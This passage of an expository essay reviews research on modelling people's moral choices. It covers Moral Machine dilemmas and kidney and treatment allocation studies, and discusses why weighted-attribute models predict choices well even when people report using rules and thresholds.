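In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can stay on course or swerve, and either way it kills one group and spares the other. The site draws the groups from twenty kinds of character, including girls, old men, male and female doctors, pregnant women, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. It varies nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each session has 13 dilemmas,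 and visitors must pick one of the two groups in each. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this forced choice is why the public appears to favor treating lives unequally.

Awad and colleagues calculated from the answers how much each attribute changes the probability that visitors spare a group, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for the younger group than for the older one, so visitors spared the younger group about three times in four.

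Such an average isn't a weight and can't predict much by itself. Visitors also preferred to spare people who were crossing legally. To predict whom they will spare when a boy crosses on a red light and an old man on a green one, we need a model that combines the two preferences.

### A simple model against a neural network

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, built such a model from 15.2 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. They gave each of the twenty characters a utility, added up the utilities in each group, and applied the logistic choice rule to the two totals. A second version, with 22 adjustable numbers, also subtracted a fixed penalty from a group's total if the car had to swerve to save the group and another if the group was crossing illegally.

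For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues trained a neural network with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers, which could combine the same information in almost any way, not just by adding it up. For example, it could treat a girl on the left differently from a girl on the right, or give the traffic light no weight whenever there was a dog in the road. They fitted every model to 80 per cent of the decisions and tested it on the rest, so a model could not succeed by memorising the answers.

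| Model | Correct predictions on new decisions |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Utilities of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Utilities and penalties | 75.6% |
| Utilities and penalties, with added features and interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

Guessing would be right half the time, but no model that makes one prediction per dilemma could always be right, because visitors who saw the same dilemma often disagreed. Agrawal and colleagues estimated the limit by predicting the most common choice in each dilemma, which was right 80.4 per cent of the time. That estimate is somewhat too high, because they calculated it from the same decisions it was predicting. Even by that estimate, the model, which has 22 fitted numbers and was right 75.6 per cent of the time, achieved about 84 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing.

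An additive model's accuracy depends on its weights, however. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), a conference paper based on a slightly different set of decisions, the same researchers also tried a model that only counts characters, giving every human and animal the same weight. It got 57.1 per cent of decisions right. Letting humans count for more than animals raised this to 63.0 per cent, and giving each character its own utility raised it to 73.2 per cent.

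In the conference paper, which model predicted best also depended on the amount of data. The simple models beat the neural network when trained on as many decisions as a large laboratory experiment might collect, and the neural network overtook them only with more than 100,000 decisions. A kidney survey with 8,092 answers is well below that. If a neural network fails to beat fitted weights on such a survey, it may have had too few examples to learn any patterns the weights miss.

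### What the simple model missed

Despite its overall accuracy, the simple model makes some bad mistakes. In one dilemma, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally in front of the car, and the car can avoid her only by swerving into a cat that is crossing legally. In the data, 77.9 per cent of visitors saved the woman. The simple model predicted 41.1 per cent, and the neural network predicted 79.7 per cent.

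The simple model goes wrong here because it is additive, so it must subtract the same penalties whether the other group is a cat or a doctor. It gives the woman more weight than the cat, but the penalties for making the car swerve and for her breaking the law together outweigh the difference. Visitors instead seem to put humans before animals, with little regard for the traffic light. This interaction looks rather like a rule. Visitors treated age in a similar way. When a boy was crossing illegally and an old man legally, with the car heading for the boy, 35.0 per cent of visitors saved the old man, while the simple model predicted 64.7 per cent.

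To find such mistakes among millions of dilemmas, Agrawal and colleagues looked for cases where the simple model's predictions differed from the neural network's. The network had learned from all the similar dilemmas at once, so it was less likely to follow a freak result. Comparing the simple model directly with the data was less useful because the largest gaps were mostly noise. In the dilemma with the largest gap, 99.4 per cent of 649 visitors had apparently chosen to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, and in each one only 11 to 26 per cent chose to kill the humans, so a model that predicted a much lower figure than 99.4 per cent was probably right.

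They worked through these disagreements in four rounds. They first added six features that mark a dilemma as a particular kind of contrast, such as humans against animals or young against old, which raised accuracy from 75.6 to 76.0 per cent. Adding further contrasts, such as doctors against other people, raised it to 76.4. They then added combinations of contrasts with the traffic light and the need to swerve. Combinations of two did not change accuracy, but combinations of three raised it to 76.8, the same as the neural network.

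This work changed the accuracy by 12 decisions in every thousand. Most dilemmas don't involve the special cases, and in many that do, the model already predicted the more popular choice, so a better estimate of that choice's popularity didn't add correct predictions. Stopping at 22 numbers would have been reasonable for a researcher who only wanted a high score, but not for someone designing a system that would have to choose between a pregnant woman and a cat.

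The repair also has a theoretical drawback, because the improved model gives a group of humans its bonus only when the other group consists of animals. The group's score therefore depends on what it is compared with. In the original model, each group had the same score in every dilemma, which ruled out circular preferences. The improved model doesn't rule them out, so strictly speaking it is no longer a utility function.

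Patterns found by searching a large dataset may be accidents, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of them in new experiments with preregistered hypotheses. In one test, people chose between saving a child and an old person, and then between the same two with an adult added to each side. An additive model predicts the same choice both times, because the added adults cancel out. When the child was crossing illegally, however, people were less likely to save the child's side if an adult was there too, presumably because they thought the adult should have known better. The researchers predicted a difference in 4 of 12 comparisons and found it in 3, and they found no difference in 7 of the 8 where they predicted none.

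In another experiment, people had to save either a human or a dog. They saved a criminal 11 to 28 per cent less often than they saved a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary adult man. The rule that humans come before animals evidently had an exception, and the researchers had already had to build one into their model. The remaining experiment concerned pedestrians at crossings without a signal. People judged an athlete in the car's path about halfway between someone crossing legally and someone crossing illegally, and a large person almost as harshly as if there had been a red light.

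These effects resemble the exceptions and excuses that people give when they explain a moral judgement, so they interest psychologists more than forecasters. But they don't show how anyone reached a decision. The final model matches the neural network by adding up a longer list of terms, and few visitors can have considered all of those terms while they looked at the pictures.

### What an average can hide

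Someone who knew the majority's choice in every dilemma would still mispredict about a fifth of the Moral Machine decisions. The visitors who made those decisions may have clicked carelessly or held settled views that most people don't share, and pooled data can't distinguish the two. The twenty people interviewed about the patient with a dependent split 12 to 8, so a model that makes the same prediction for everyone can be right about at most 12 of them, even if each person would give the same answer every time.

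An average weight can also describe a preference that nobody has. If half the visitors strongly prefer to spare women and the other half equally strongly prefer to spare men, the average weight for sex is zero, just as it would be if nobody cared.

Awad and colleagues looked for divisions of this sort among the 492,921 visitors who filled in a questionnaire. Age, education, sex, income, politics and religion made little difference to any of the nine preferences. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, though the preference was stronger among women. This is good evidence that these six characteristics do not divide visitors into groups with opposite preferences, but visitors who share all six can still answer in opposite ways.

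Differences between countries were easier to see. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their average preferences and found three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia than elsewhere. In the cluster of mostly Latin American countries and places with French influence, the preference for sparing humans over pets was weaker, and the preferences for sparing women and fit people were stronger. Participants chose to play the online game, so these averages may not represent everyone in their countries.

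Estimating weights for each person can keep averages from hiding disagreement. Noothigattu and colleagues did this for 1.3 million visitors, using 23 weights each and a choice rule based on the normal curve, which behaves much like the logistic one. But visitors had answered only about 14 questions each on average. With fewer questions than weights, at least one set of weights will nearly always reproduce all of a visitor's answers. Usually many sets do, and they predict different answers to the next question. In the team's simulations, which used only ten weights and imaginary voters who followed the model, 30 answers per voter identified the group's preferred option 84.3 per cent of the time, and 100 answers per voter did so 92.4 per cent of the time.

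They then averaged all 1.3 million sets of weights into a single one, so that a car could make a decision in a fraction of a second. The averaged model made the same choice as the individual models combined in 98.2 per cent of test cases with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. These figures measure how closely the average matches the individual models, not how accurately the system predicts people, and would be just as high if the individual models described the visitors poorly.

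The remaining disagreements arise because a person with large weights can shift the average weight a lot but still has only one vote. Suppose two visitors each give an attribute a weight of −1 and a third gives it a weight of 3. If two groups differ by one unit of this attribute, the first two visitors each have a 16 per cent chance of choosing the group with more of it, while the third is almost certain to choose that group. On average, the three choose that group about 44 per cent of the time, but the average weight is ⅓, which is positive, so the averaged model selects that group.

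In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) found a better way to use a small number of answers. They assumed that each visitor's weights vary around those typical of a group, such as a country. If someone has answered few questions, the model estimates that their weights are close to the group's, and it moves that estimate away only as their answers require. It also learns which weights are correlated. A visitor who cares a lot about infants probably cares about pregnant women too, so an answer about one helps estimate the weight given to the other.

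Kim and colleagues fitted the model to visitors' first eight answers and used it to predict the remaining five. It predicted them better than two models that gave everyone the same weights, and better than one that estimated each visitor's weights in isolation. The gain over shared weights is evidence that visitors differ from one another in ways that persist across questions. In a sample of 99 Danes, the estimated weights varied noticeably from person to person, even though Denmark is small and fairly homogeneous.

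Kim and colleagues went further and argued that their model represents how people resolve moral dilemmas. In 22,451 decisions by American visitors, people took longer when the model's predicted probability of swerving was close to one half. Someone weighing two nearly equal scores would be expected to slow down in these cases, but so would someone using a lexicographic rule, who has to go on to a second attribute when the first is tied. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes the related objection that Kim and colleagues assumed that visitors decide by utility, whereas people may use other criteria.

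Researchers fitting weights to the Moral Machine data still have to decide whose weights to estimate. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fitted a Bradley-Terry model with 24 weights to each country. It excluded countries with fewer than 1,000 complete dilemmas and those where the model got less than half of its own training data right, a low bar because random guessing would get half right. It then treated each of the 137 remaining countries as a single voter. Such an analysis would turn Denmark's 99 differing sets of weights into one voter. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and judges language models by how far they are from a single list of nine numbers, the average preferences of all visitors worldwide. A language model could match that list exactly and still differ from every visitor on something.

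*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyzes each person separately but includes only people who gave between 100 and 500 answers. This largely avoids having more weights than answers. But everyone in the sample completed the equivalent of at least seven full Moral Machine sessions, so they may not be typical even of the site's visitors.

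## What rules do people follow when they choose between patients?

Several procedures can often lead to the same choices, so some researchers ask people to explain their choices as they make them. Keswani and colleagues did this in the kidney interviews mentioned earlier, which they held online between January and July 2024. They asked each of the twenty Americans to imagine joining a hospital committee that was designing new rules for allocating kidneys.

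The interviewers first asked each person which facts about a patient should count and which should not, then asked about any items on a standard list that the person had not mentioned. Nearly everyone said without prompting that age was relevant, and nearly everyone ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation. People disagreed about whether dependents, obesity and criminal records should count.

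Each person then thought aloud about three pairs of patients. In the first pair, which was tailored to each interviewee, the patients differed only in two attributes that the interviewee had just called relevant, and each attribute favoured a different patient. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and described patients by life-years gained, dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years waited and serious crimes committed. In the second pair, patient A had a normal weight, had one more dependent and would gain about five more years of life, while B had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours. Fourteen people chose A and six chose B. The interviewees split 12 to 8 on the third pair, which resembles the example at the start.

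### From six attributes to one

Interviewees usually began by dropping attributes. Most thought working hours were irrelevant and ignored them, even though the patients' hours differed a lot. Seven also ignored small differences in attributes they did care about. One of them decided that B's two extra years of waiting were too few to matter, and gave the kidney to A because A would gain more life-years.

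Others kept an attribute but simplified it. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and one of them explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. Four counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years. That cut-off probably came from the interviewers, who had told everyone at the start that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

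In all, 10 of the 20 people used thresholds or treated an attribute non-linearly in some other way. Two people also said that dependents matter only if the children, or the patient, are young, an interaction that an additive model can't represent.

Interviewees also ranked the attributes. One put life-years first and looked at dependents only if the life-years were close, which is the kind of rule Tversky studied. Others ranked more loosely. One who valued waiting time said a new arrival with one year to live should still come before a patient who had waited ten years but needed the kidney less.

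In difficult cases, eight people based their choice on one prominent attribute. Faced with the third pair, one interviewee admitted to being indecisive and chose B for the ten extra years of life. Another chose A because A had waited longer, after concluding that the other pros and cons cancelled out. This second person seems to have compared all the other attributes before turning to waiting time, so "decides by waiting time" would leave out most of the procedure.

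Four people awarded points. In the second pair, one gave A three points, for dependents, life-years and weight, and gave B two, for working hours and waiting time. This is tallying, except that the person then said dependents and life-years counted for more. The interviewee who ranked life-years first was also one of the four, so one person may use different procedures for different pairs.

### Weights without numbers

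After the comparisons, the interviewers described five strategies and asked how well each matched what the person had done. The strategies were to follow one's gut, choose the option one would regret least, choose the most satisfying option, string together if-then statements with cut-offs, or give each attribute a priority weight. Most people said the weights described them best, with the if-then statements second, and some said that weighing was exactly what they had been trying to do. Taken at face value, these answers are good evidence for a weighted-attribute model.

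When the interviewers asked about the weights, however, people could say only which attributes weighed more than others. This is at most weak evidence against weighing, since someone who can tell which of two bags is heavier usually can't say how many grams either weighs. The wording of the question is a bigger problem. It described people who "add and/or compare the weights", which also fits someone who compares the attributes' importance and goes with the most important one. None of the other four strategies described deciding by a single attribute, although eight interviewees had just done so. The ratings therefore can't distinguish people who add up scores from people who follow a lexicographic rule.

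Some interviewees also confused the method they had used with the policy they would recommend. The set-up encouraged this by asking them to imagine writing rules for a hospital. Keswani and colleagues concluded that the five descriptions were not very useful, and that people revealed more in the reasons they gave while choosing.

Those reasons can be unreliable too. One interviewee gave waiting time more weight in the third pair than in the second, explaining that the patients in the third pair were closer in number of dependents and expected years of life. But other interviewees' comments suggest that the patients differed by one dependent in both pairs, and that the gap in life-years was about five years in the second pair and ten in the third. If so, the explanation is factually wrong, and something else made waiting time seem more important.

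Six people expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and four people changed their opinions during the interview. One of them had ruled out working hours, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A single rule or set of weights fitted to the whole interview would misdescribe anyone who changed their mind about what matters partway through.

Twenty interviews can show that some people reason in these ways, but not how many. Even in a random sample of the public, a count of 10 in 20 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. The interviewees were not a random sample. Thirteen were women, and on average they placed themselves well towards the liberal end of a political scale. The researchers also chose pairs of patients that they expected people to find difficult, so the interviews may overstate how often people need a special rule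 to decide. People tended to decide quickly when every relevant attribute favoured the same patient.

In a similar study, *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice*, Whitty, Walker and colleagues (2014) found stronger evidence of weighing. They recorded 24 staff and students at an Australian university as they chose which of two health programmes to fund, and found clear evidence that participants traded attributes off against each other. Only one participant seemed to tally, giving three ticks to one programme and two to the other.

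Whitty and colleagues counted it as trading whenever someone indicated that they would consider giving up one attribute for another. In one of their examples, a participant reads through every attribute of both programmes and then picks one programme "for early diagnosis", giving no other reason. Keswani and colleagues might well have classified this as a choice based on a prominent feature, so two teams could report different procedures after hearing the same words.

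Asking people about their strategy afterwards seems to work worse than having them think aloud. The National Cancer Registry's *Our respondents didn't understand these questions* (2016) reports interviews with 17 cancer survivors who had chosen between types of follow-up care and then answered questions about how they had chosen. The survivors found these questions difficult, and their answers often didn't match the preferences they had just expressed.

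### Testing rules against choices

Collecting enough of people's choices can show whether they follow the rules they describe. In *Allocating health care resources*, Ahlert and Schwettmann (2017) asked 162 German students to act as a physician and divide a fixed amount of treatment time between two patients. Each patient had a health score from 0 (death) to 100 (perfect health), and each unit of time raised it by a fixed number of points. The students solved 16 such problems and then described in their own words how they had decided.

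In the first problem, a physician has 30 units of time to divide between two patients. The healthier patient starts at 40 points and gains 2 points per unit. The sicker patient starts at 10 and gains 1.

| Time for healthier / sicker patient | Health afterwards | Rule that selects this division | Students choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 0 | 100 / 10 | Largest total gain | 5.6% |
| 25 / 5 | 90 / 15 | | 1.2% |
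| 20 / 10 | 80 / 20 | Time in proportion to effectiveness | 11.1% |
| 15 / 15 | 70 / 25 | Equal time | 20.4% |
| 10 / 20 | 60 / 30 | Equal gains | 44.4% |
| 5 / 25 | 50 / 35 | | 16.0% |
| 0 / 30 | 40 / 40 | Equal final health | 1.2% |

Counting how many answers agree with a rule is not a fair test, because a vague rule agrees with almost anything. "Treat both patients" fits 93 per cent of these answers, but it also allows five of the seven divisions. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a measure of predictive success that corrects for this:

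m = r − a

Here r is the hit rate, the share of answers that fit the rule, and a is the area, the share of possible answers that the rule allows. If people chose at random, r would roughly equal a, and the measure would be about zero. A negative value means people avoid the answers the rule allows. In the first problem, "treat both patients" scores 0.93 − 0.71 = 0.22. "Equal gains" fits only 44 per cent of the answers but allows just one division in seven, so it scores 0.44 − 0.14 = 0.30.

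Ahlert and Schwettmann reported the average hit rate and area for each of six rules over all 16 problems. Subtracting a rule's area from its hit rate gives its score.

| Rule | Area | Hit rate, all students | Selten's measure | Hit rate, students who described the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 18% | 39% | 0.21 | 66% |
| Treat both patients | 74% | 95% | 0.21 | 96% |
| Favour the sicker patient | 53% | 63% | 0.09 | 72% |
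| Equal time | 18% | 26% | 0.08 | 49% |
| Equal final health | 18% | 18% | 0.00 | 38% |
| Largest total gain | 18% | 7% | −0.11 | 11% |

Students who described a rule followed it more often than the students as a whole did, so their accounts were informative. But they wrote the accounts after solving all the problems and may simply have summarised their answers, which makes the match less impressive. They also did not follow their rules strictly. Of the 31 students who described equal gains, only six chose it every time. Of the eight who mentioned the largest total gain, five never chose it, and some mentioned it only to explain why they departed from it.

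About a third of the students who described their reasoning combined two or more principles with conditions. One student preferred equal time but would give more to the sicker patient if the other was in good health. About a fifth used thresholds, such as bringing a patient up to 50 points so that life would be reasonably liveable.

The students' choices also provided some evidence of thresholds, independently of what they wrote. Ahlert and Schwettmann compared problems that differed only in the patients' starting health, and used Selten's measure to test competing predictions about how the division of time would change. When the patients were similarly healthy, the most successful prediction was that the division would not change. When one was much sicker, it was that lowering a patient's starting health would not reduce that patient's time. This resembles the interviewees' habit of ignoring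 small differences, although it rests on only four comparisons.

They also tested whether students kept the healthier patient ahead after treatment. This rule had a significantly positive score in 11 of the 14 problems where it could fail. Its score was negative in the other three, where the sicker patient also gained more from each unit of time. Many students were evidently willing to let the sicker patient catch up when need and effectiveness both favoured that patient. They may have been following a conditional rule or adding the two considerations together.

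Another problem, identical to the first except that the healthier patient starts at 70 instead of 40, is just as hard to interpret. The most popular answer, chosen by 43 per cent of students, gave 5 units to the healthier patient and 25 to the sicker one. This lies between equal gains and the listed option closest to equal final health, so students may have been weighing those two goals against each other. They could also have followed a two-step rule, first ruling out any option that left a patient untreated, then choosing the remaining option that made the patients' final health most equal.

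More than 60 per cent of the students who described their reasoning said that nobody should go without treatment. No one can follow that rule when allocating a single kidney, so people who divide treatment time may have to use quite different procedures for goods that cannot be divided.

An earlier experiment comes closer to that situation, because the allocators usually could not help everyone. In *Which patients do I treat?* (Ahlert, Felder and Vogt, 2012), 58 economics and medical students distributed a budget among seven recipients, each of whom needed a minimum amount to benefit at all. The researchers compared each student's choices with those of four ideal types. They classified no one as maximising the total payoff, and 22 students as maximising the number of people served. Allocators can serve the most people with a simple procedure, starting with the recipient who needs least and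 working upwards until the money runs out.

The payment scheme may have encouraged that choice, however. Allocators received a share of the recipients' payoffs and paid a fine for each person they failed to serve. With the smaller of two budgets, an allocator who always served as many people as possible would have earned 99 per cent of what a purely selfish one could. A very large weight on the number of people served would produce the same choices.

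### Which principles people call fair

Other researchers ask people to judge the rules directly. For *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* (2016), Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues surveyed 1,267 people in Switzerland, including lay people, general practitioners and medical students. Respondents rated the fairness of nine principles for allocating 100 kidneys among 500 patients, then rated the same principles for hospital beds in a flu epidemic and for hip replacements.

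For kidneys, 84 per cent of lay people considered it fair to treat the sickest first, and 70 per cent considered it fair to go by the waiting list. General practitioners gave their highest rating to prognosis, which favours the patients likely to survive longest with the transplant. Of the general practitioners, 80 per cent considered prognosis fair and 75 per cent considered treating the sickest first fair. After adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics, Krütli and colleagues found that the odds of calling prognosis fair were more than three times as high for general practitioners as for lay people. They suggest this is because estimating survival takes medical knowledge.

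When general practitioners had to name the single fairest principle for allocating kidneys, they favoured a combination of youth, prognosis and a lottery. Their answers changed with the resource being allocated, while lay people gave much the same answers for kidneys, hospital beds and hip replacements. A rule or set of weights that describes how a doctor would allocate kidneys may therefore not describe how the same doctor would allocate hospital beds.

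These ratings are further from actual decisions than the interviews are. At least 53 per cent of lay people must have called both "sickest first" and the waiting list fair, since the two percentages add up to 153. The principles conflict whenever the sicker patient joined the list later, and the ratings don't show whether people who called both fair would then rank one above the other or trade them off. Some may not have seen a conflict, since several of the American interviewees valued waiting time because they took it as a sign of how urgently a patient needed the kidney.

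### Watching where people look

Eye-tracking can record which information people use without asking them. In *Modelling moral choice as a diffusion process dependent on visual fixations*, Pärnamets, Balkenius and Richardson (2014) fitted two versions of a diffusion model to people's choices between two moral options. In such a model, evidence builds up noisily until it favours one option strongly enough to trigger a choice. The version in which this build-up depended on where the person was looking fitted the data better.

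Gaze may influence the choice as well as reflect it. For the thesis *Observing and influencing*, researchers monitored people's eyes while they deliberated about a moral question and used the direction of their gaze to time the decision. This biased the participants' choices towards an option the researchers had picked at random. The participants did not know this, so they could not have mentioned it in an interview.

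In *Cognitive processes in social and moral decision making*, Rahal (2018) tracked people's eyes during a choice with real consequences. Participants could leave a donation for a cataract operation with the child it was meant for, or move the money to pay for operations on a group of other children. People who generally favour moral rules over good outcomes looked less than the others at whom the money was meant for, and more at what the operations cost. They also put more effort into deciding, so following a moral rule is not the same as using a heuristic.

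The participants with the strongest preference for good outcomes decided fastest and inspected the least information. They may have been using a one-reason rule, such as helping the larger number of children, but eye movements don't show how people combined the information they looked at.

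## If people use shortcuts, why do weighted models predict them so well?

Half of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed used thresholds or treated an attribute non-linearly in some other way. A model that gives every unit of an attribute the same weight doesn't seem to make many mistakes about people like them, although we would expect it to. Cousins and colleagues fitted models to kidney allocation choices from two studies, one with 15 participants who gave about 383 usable answers each and one with 40 who gave about 330 each. They fitted every model separately to each person, using a random 70 per cent of that person's answers, and tested it on the rest, repeating this 20 times with different random splits.

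One of the models was a logistic classifier, a weighted-attribute model with the logistic choice rule. Another was a two-stage model that Cousins and colleagues built to capture heuristics. They also ran the models on five simulated decision-makers that they had programmed with rules from the interviews.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated rule-followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic classifier | 90% | 89% | 85% |
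| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model outperformed the plain weighted model by four points on the simulated rule-followers, but by at most one point on real people. Real people may follow rules less than they say they do, or their rules may be hard to detect from answers of this kind. To judge between these explanations, we need to know what the two-stage model can detect.

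### Editing each attribute, then adding up

In the first stage of the model, the person edits each patient's attributes, for example by ignoring one, reducing the number of dependents to "any" or "none", or counting later life-years less than earlier ones. In the second stage, the person combines the edited values and chooses. This stage could in principle be a tally or a decision by the most prominent attribute, but in the version that Cousins and colleagues fitted, the person adds up the edited values.

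The fitted model learns a number for every value of each attribute. As the attribute increases, these numbers can stay level or move in one direction, but they can't both rise and fall. One attribute, chosen to suit the person, can also change how the others are edited. The model is therefore additive, or a set of additive models, one for each value of the chosen attribute. Its main difference from the logistic classifier is that an attribute's contribution need not be linear.

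Cousins and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for this form. They start from five axioms about the probability that a person chooses one patient over another:

1. The probability does not depend on which patient the person sees first.
2. The probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C are enough to calculate the probability of choosing A over C.
3. For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, some possible rival produces exactly that probability.
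4. The effect of changing one attribute and the effect of changing another are enough to calculate the effect of changing both.
5. The fourth axiom holds except for certain attributes that set the context. (This is a weaker alternative to the fourth.)

From the first three axioms, their factoring theorem derives a score h for each patient and an S-shaped curve σ, such as the logistic one, so that

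P(A over B) = σ(h(A) − h(B))

The fourth axiom makes h a sum with one term for each attribute. Replacing it with the fifth axiom lets those terms depend on the context attributes.

Deriving a sum seems to need a stronger axiom. Suppose someone gives each patient positive marks for need and for benefit, adds them, and chooses in proportion to the totals, so that she chooses a patient with 6 marks over one with 3 two times in three. She satisfies the first four axioms. If one change makes the odds of choosing the new patient over the old one 1.5 to 1, and another makes them 2 to 1, both together always make them 2.5 to 1. But an extra mark for benefit changes her odds a lot when the patient has few marks for need and only a little when the patient has many, so no sum of separate terms can produce her probabilities. This matters little for predicting which patient she favours, because her totals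 still rank the patients correctly.

More awkwardly, four of the five simulated decision-makers break the second axiom, because they always choose the patient their rule favours and pick at random only when there is a tie. If such a decision-maker always picks A over B and C over B, we can't infer how they would choose between A and C. The theorem therefore doesn't cover people who apply a strict rule without error, although the fitted model can approximate the choices of many of them by giving patients scores that are very far apart.

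The form of the equation also gives no evidence about how anyone thinks. Cousins and colleagues show that, given only the first axiom and a list of patients, some set of scores and some rule for converting score differences into probabilities will fit any answers. If the patients have scores of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, for example, the difference is unique to each pair, so a table that lists a probability for each difference can reproduce whatever the person chooses, even A over B, B over C and C over A. The other axioms limit which answers the equation can fit, and whether people satisfy them is an empirical question.

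### One real participant and one simulated one

Cousins and colleagues describe one participant in Study One, P4, in detail. In the two-stage model of P4's choices, dependents and alcoholic drinks per day contribute the most, and past crimes contribute hardly anything. The decades of life a patient would gain matter only if the patient has no dependents. The first dependent adds much more than the second, so the model almost treats dependents as a yes-or-no attribute.

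This model predicted 78 per cent of P4's held-out choices, compared with 76 per cent for the logistic classifier and 70 per cent for a decision tree. The logistic classifier also showed that dependents and drinks mattered most and crimes least, but it did not capture the model's other details. Its accuracy was only two percentage points lower, or about two choices in a test set of average size, so the accuracies are weak evidence for the extra detail.

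Even if the detail is right, P4 may not have added anything up. Someone who first asks whether either patient has dependents, and considers life expectancy only if neither does, could produce much the same pattern. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that user studies are still needed to test how well people understand these models and how much they trust them.

We do know DM1's procedure. This simulated decision-maker from earlier awards points for more life-years, any dependents and a wait of more than six years, then adds random noise. The two-stage model predicted its choices correctly 76 per cent of the time, the logistic classifier 74 per cent and the decision tree 68 per cent. Even someone who knew the rule exactly would be right only about 80 per cent of the time, assuming half the patients have dependents, half have waited more than six years and no two gain the same number of life-years.

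The two-stage model found both of DM1's cut-offs, but it can't represent how DM1 treats life-years because it scores each patient separately. If three otherwise identical patients would gain 10, 20 and 30 years, DM1 gives the patient with more years a one-point lead in every pairing. Separate scores that produced one-point leads for 20 years over 10 and for 30 over 20 would have to produce a two-point lead for 30 over 10. DM1 breaks the second axiom for the same reason, so none of the five simulated decision-makers satisfies the axioms.

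The simulated decision-maker DM5 makes only direct comparisons of this kind, because it tallies how many attributes favour each patient. It was the only one of the five for which the two-stage model didn't beat both the logistic classifier and the neural network.

Seven of the twenty interviewees ignored small differences between patients, which the model can't express either. Whether 16 life-years counts as a tie depends on the other patient's number, so editing the 16 alone can't capture this rule. Because the model gives each patient one score, it also can't reproduce the circular choices the rule sometimes leads to. Cousins and colleagues describe their axioms as an ideal, and ask whether a model that excludes people's departures from that ideal matches the process people really use or an idealised version of it.

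### What a straight line can absorb

The two-stage model therefore misses some of the rules people report, yet it is as accurate as any model in the comparison, and a plain weighted model is almost as accurate. The surveys' design explains much of this.

Study One described patients by four attributes with three levels each: 0, 1 or 2 dependents; 1, 2 or 3 decades of life gained; and similar levels for drinks and crimes. The pairs were random, apart from some repeated pairs that Cousins and colleagues removed. The table below shows how closely linear weights can reproduce the choices of four rules on such pairs, if the person applies the rule without error. The weights are points per level, counted in the direction that helps the patient.

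| Rule | Weights | Pairs on which the weights favour the wrong patient |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic, using all four attributes in order | 27, 9, 3, 1 | None |
| Tally of all four attributes | 1, 1, 1, 1 | None, though the weights tie on another 4.4% |
| Any dependents or none; if tied, decades of life | Dependents 3, decades 1 | 7.4% |
| Decades of life if they differ by two; otherwise dependents; if those are tied, decades | Dependents 1.1, decades 1 | 2.5% |

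The lexicographic weights extend the earlier 4-2-1 construction to attributes with three levels. With four attributes, a patient who wins the tally cannot lose on total points, because that would require at least five attributes, with three won by one level and two lost by two levels.

The last rule ignores a difference of one decade, so it leads to circular choices that no scores can reproduce. But a person who follows it chooses almost exactly like someone who gives a dependent slightly more weight than a decade of life. Any model that scores patients separately, including the two-stage model, must get at least one pair in the cycle wrong, and the linear weights get only one wrong.

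In all four rules, improving a patient on one attribute never counts against that patient. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), gave a similar condition as the reason linear models work so well. He called a relationship conditionally monotone if higher values of an attribute always shift the outcome in the same direction, whatever the values of the others. A linear model will then rank most cases correctly even if the true relationship is quite curved.

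Weighted models also predict well because many pairs are easy, meaning that they need no trade-off. In Study One, 37 per cent of random pairs are easy for someone who cares about all four attributes, and 67 per cent are easy for someone who cares about only two. Interviewees most often simplified their decisions by dropping attributes, which makes those decisions *easier* for a linear model to predict.

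Where there is a real trade-off, models with quite different weights still agree most of the time. Dawes compares two scores, X + 2Y and 2X + Y, where X and Y are uncorrelated. The first gives Y four times as much weight relative to X as the second does, yet the scores correlate at 0.80. If the attributes are normally distributed, the two scores favour the same candidate in about 80 per cent of random pairs. Dawes borrowed the term "flat maximum" for this pattern, in which weights near the best ones do nearly as well. Good accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the weights are correct.

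Participants in these studies sometimes changed their answers when they saw the same pair again, which further narrows the differences in accuracy between models. Suppose a person follows the last rule in the table but makes a mistake in one choice out of ten. A perfect model of her rule would predict 90 per cent of her choices, and the linear weights would predict about 88 per cent. Accuracy varied between participants with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so a two-point gap is easy to miss.

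Finally, a survey can show a cut-off only if its patients fall on both sides of it. Four interviewees counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years. Cousins and colleagues list the waiting times in Study Two as 0, 2 and 4 years, so a participant with that rule would appear not to care about waiting. The simulated decision-makers had cut-offs at five and six years, and their patients could fall on either side, which may partly explain why the two-stage model gained more on them.

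### Formulas and minerals

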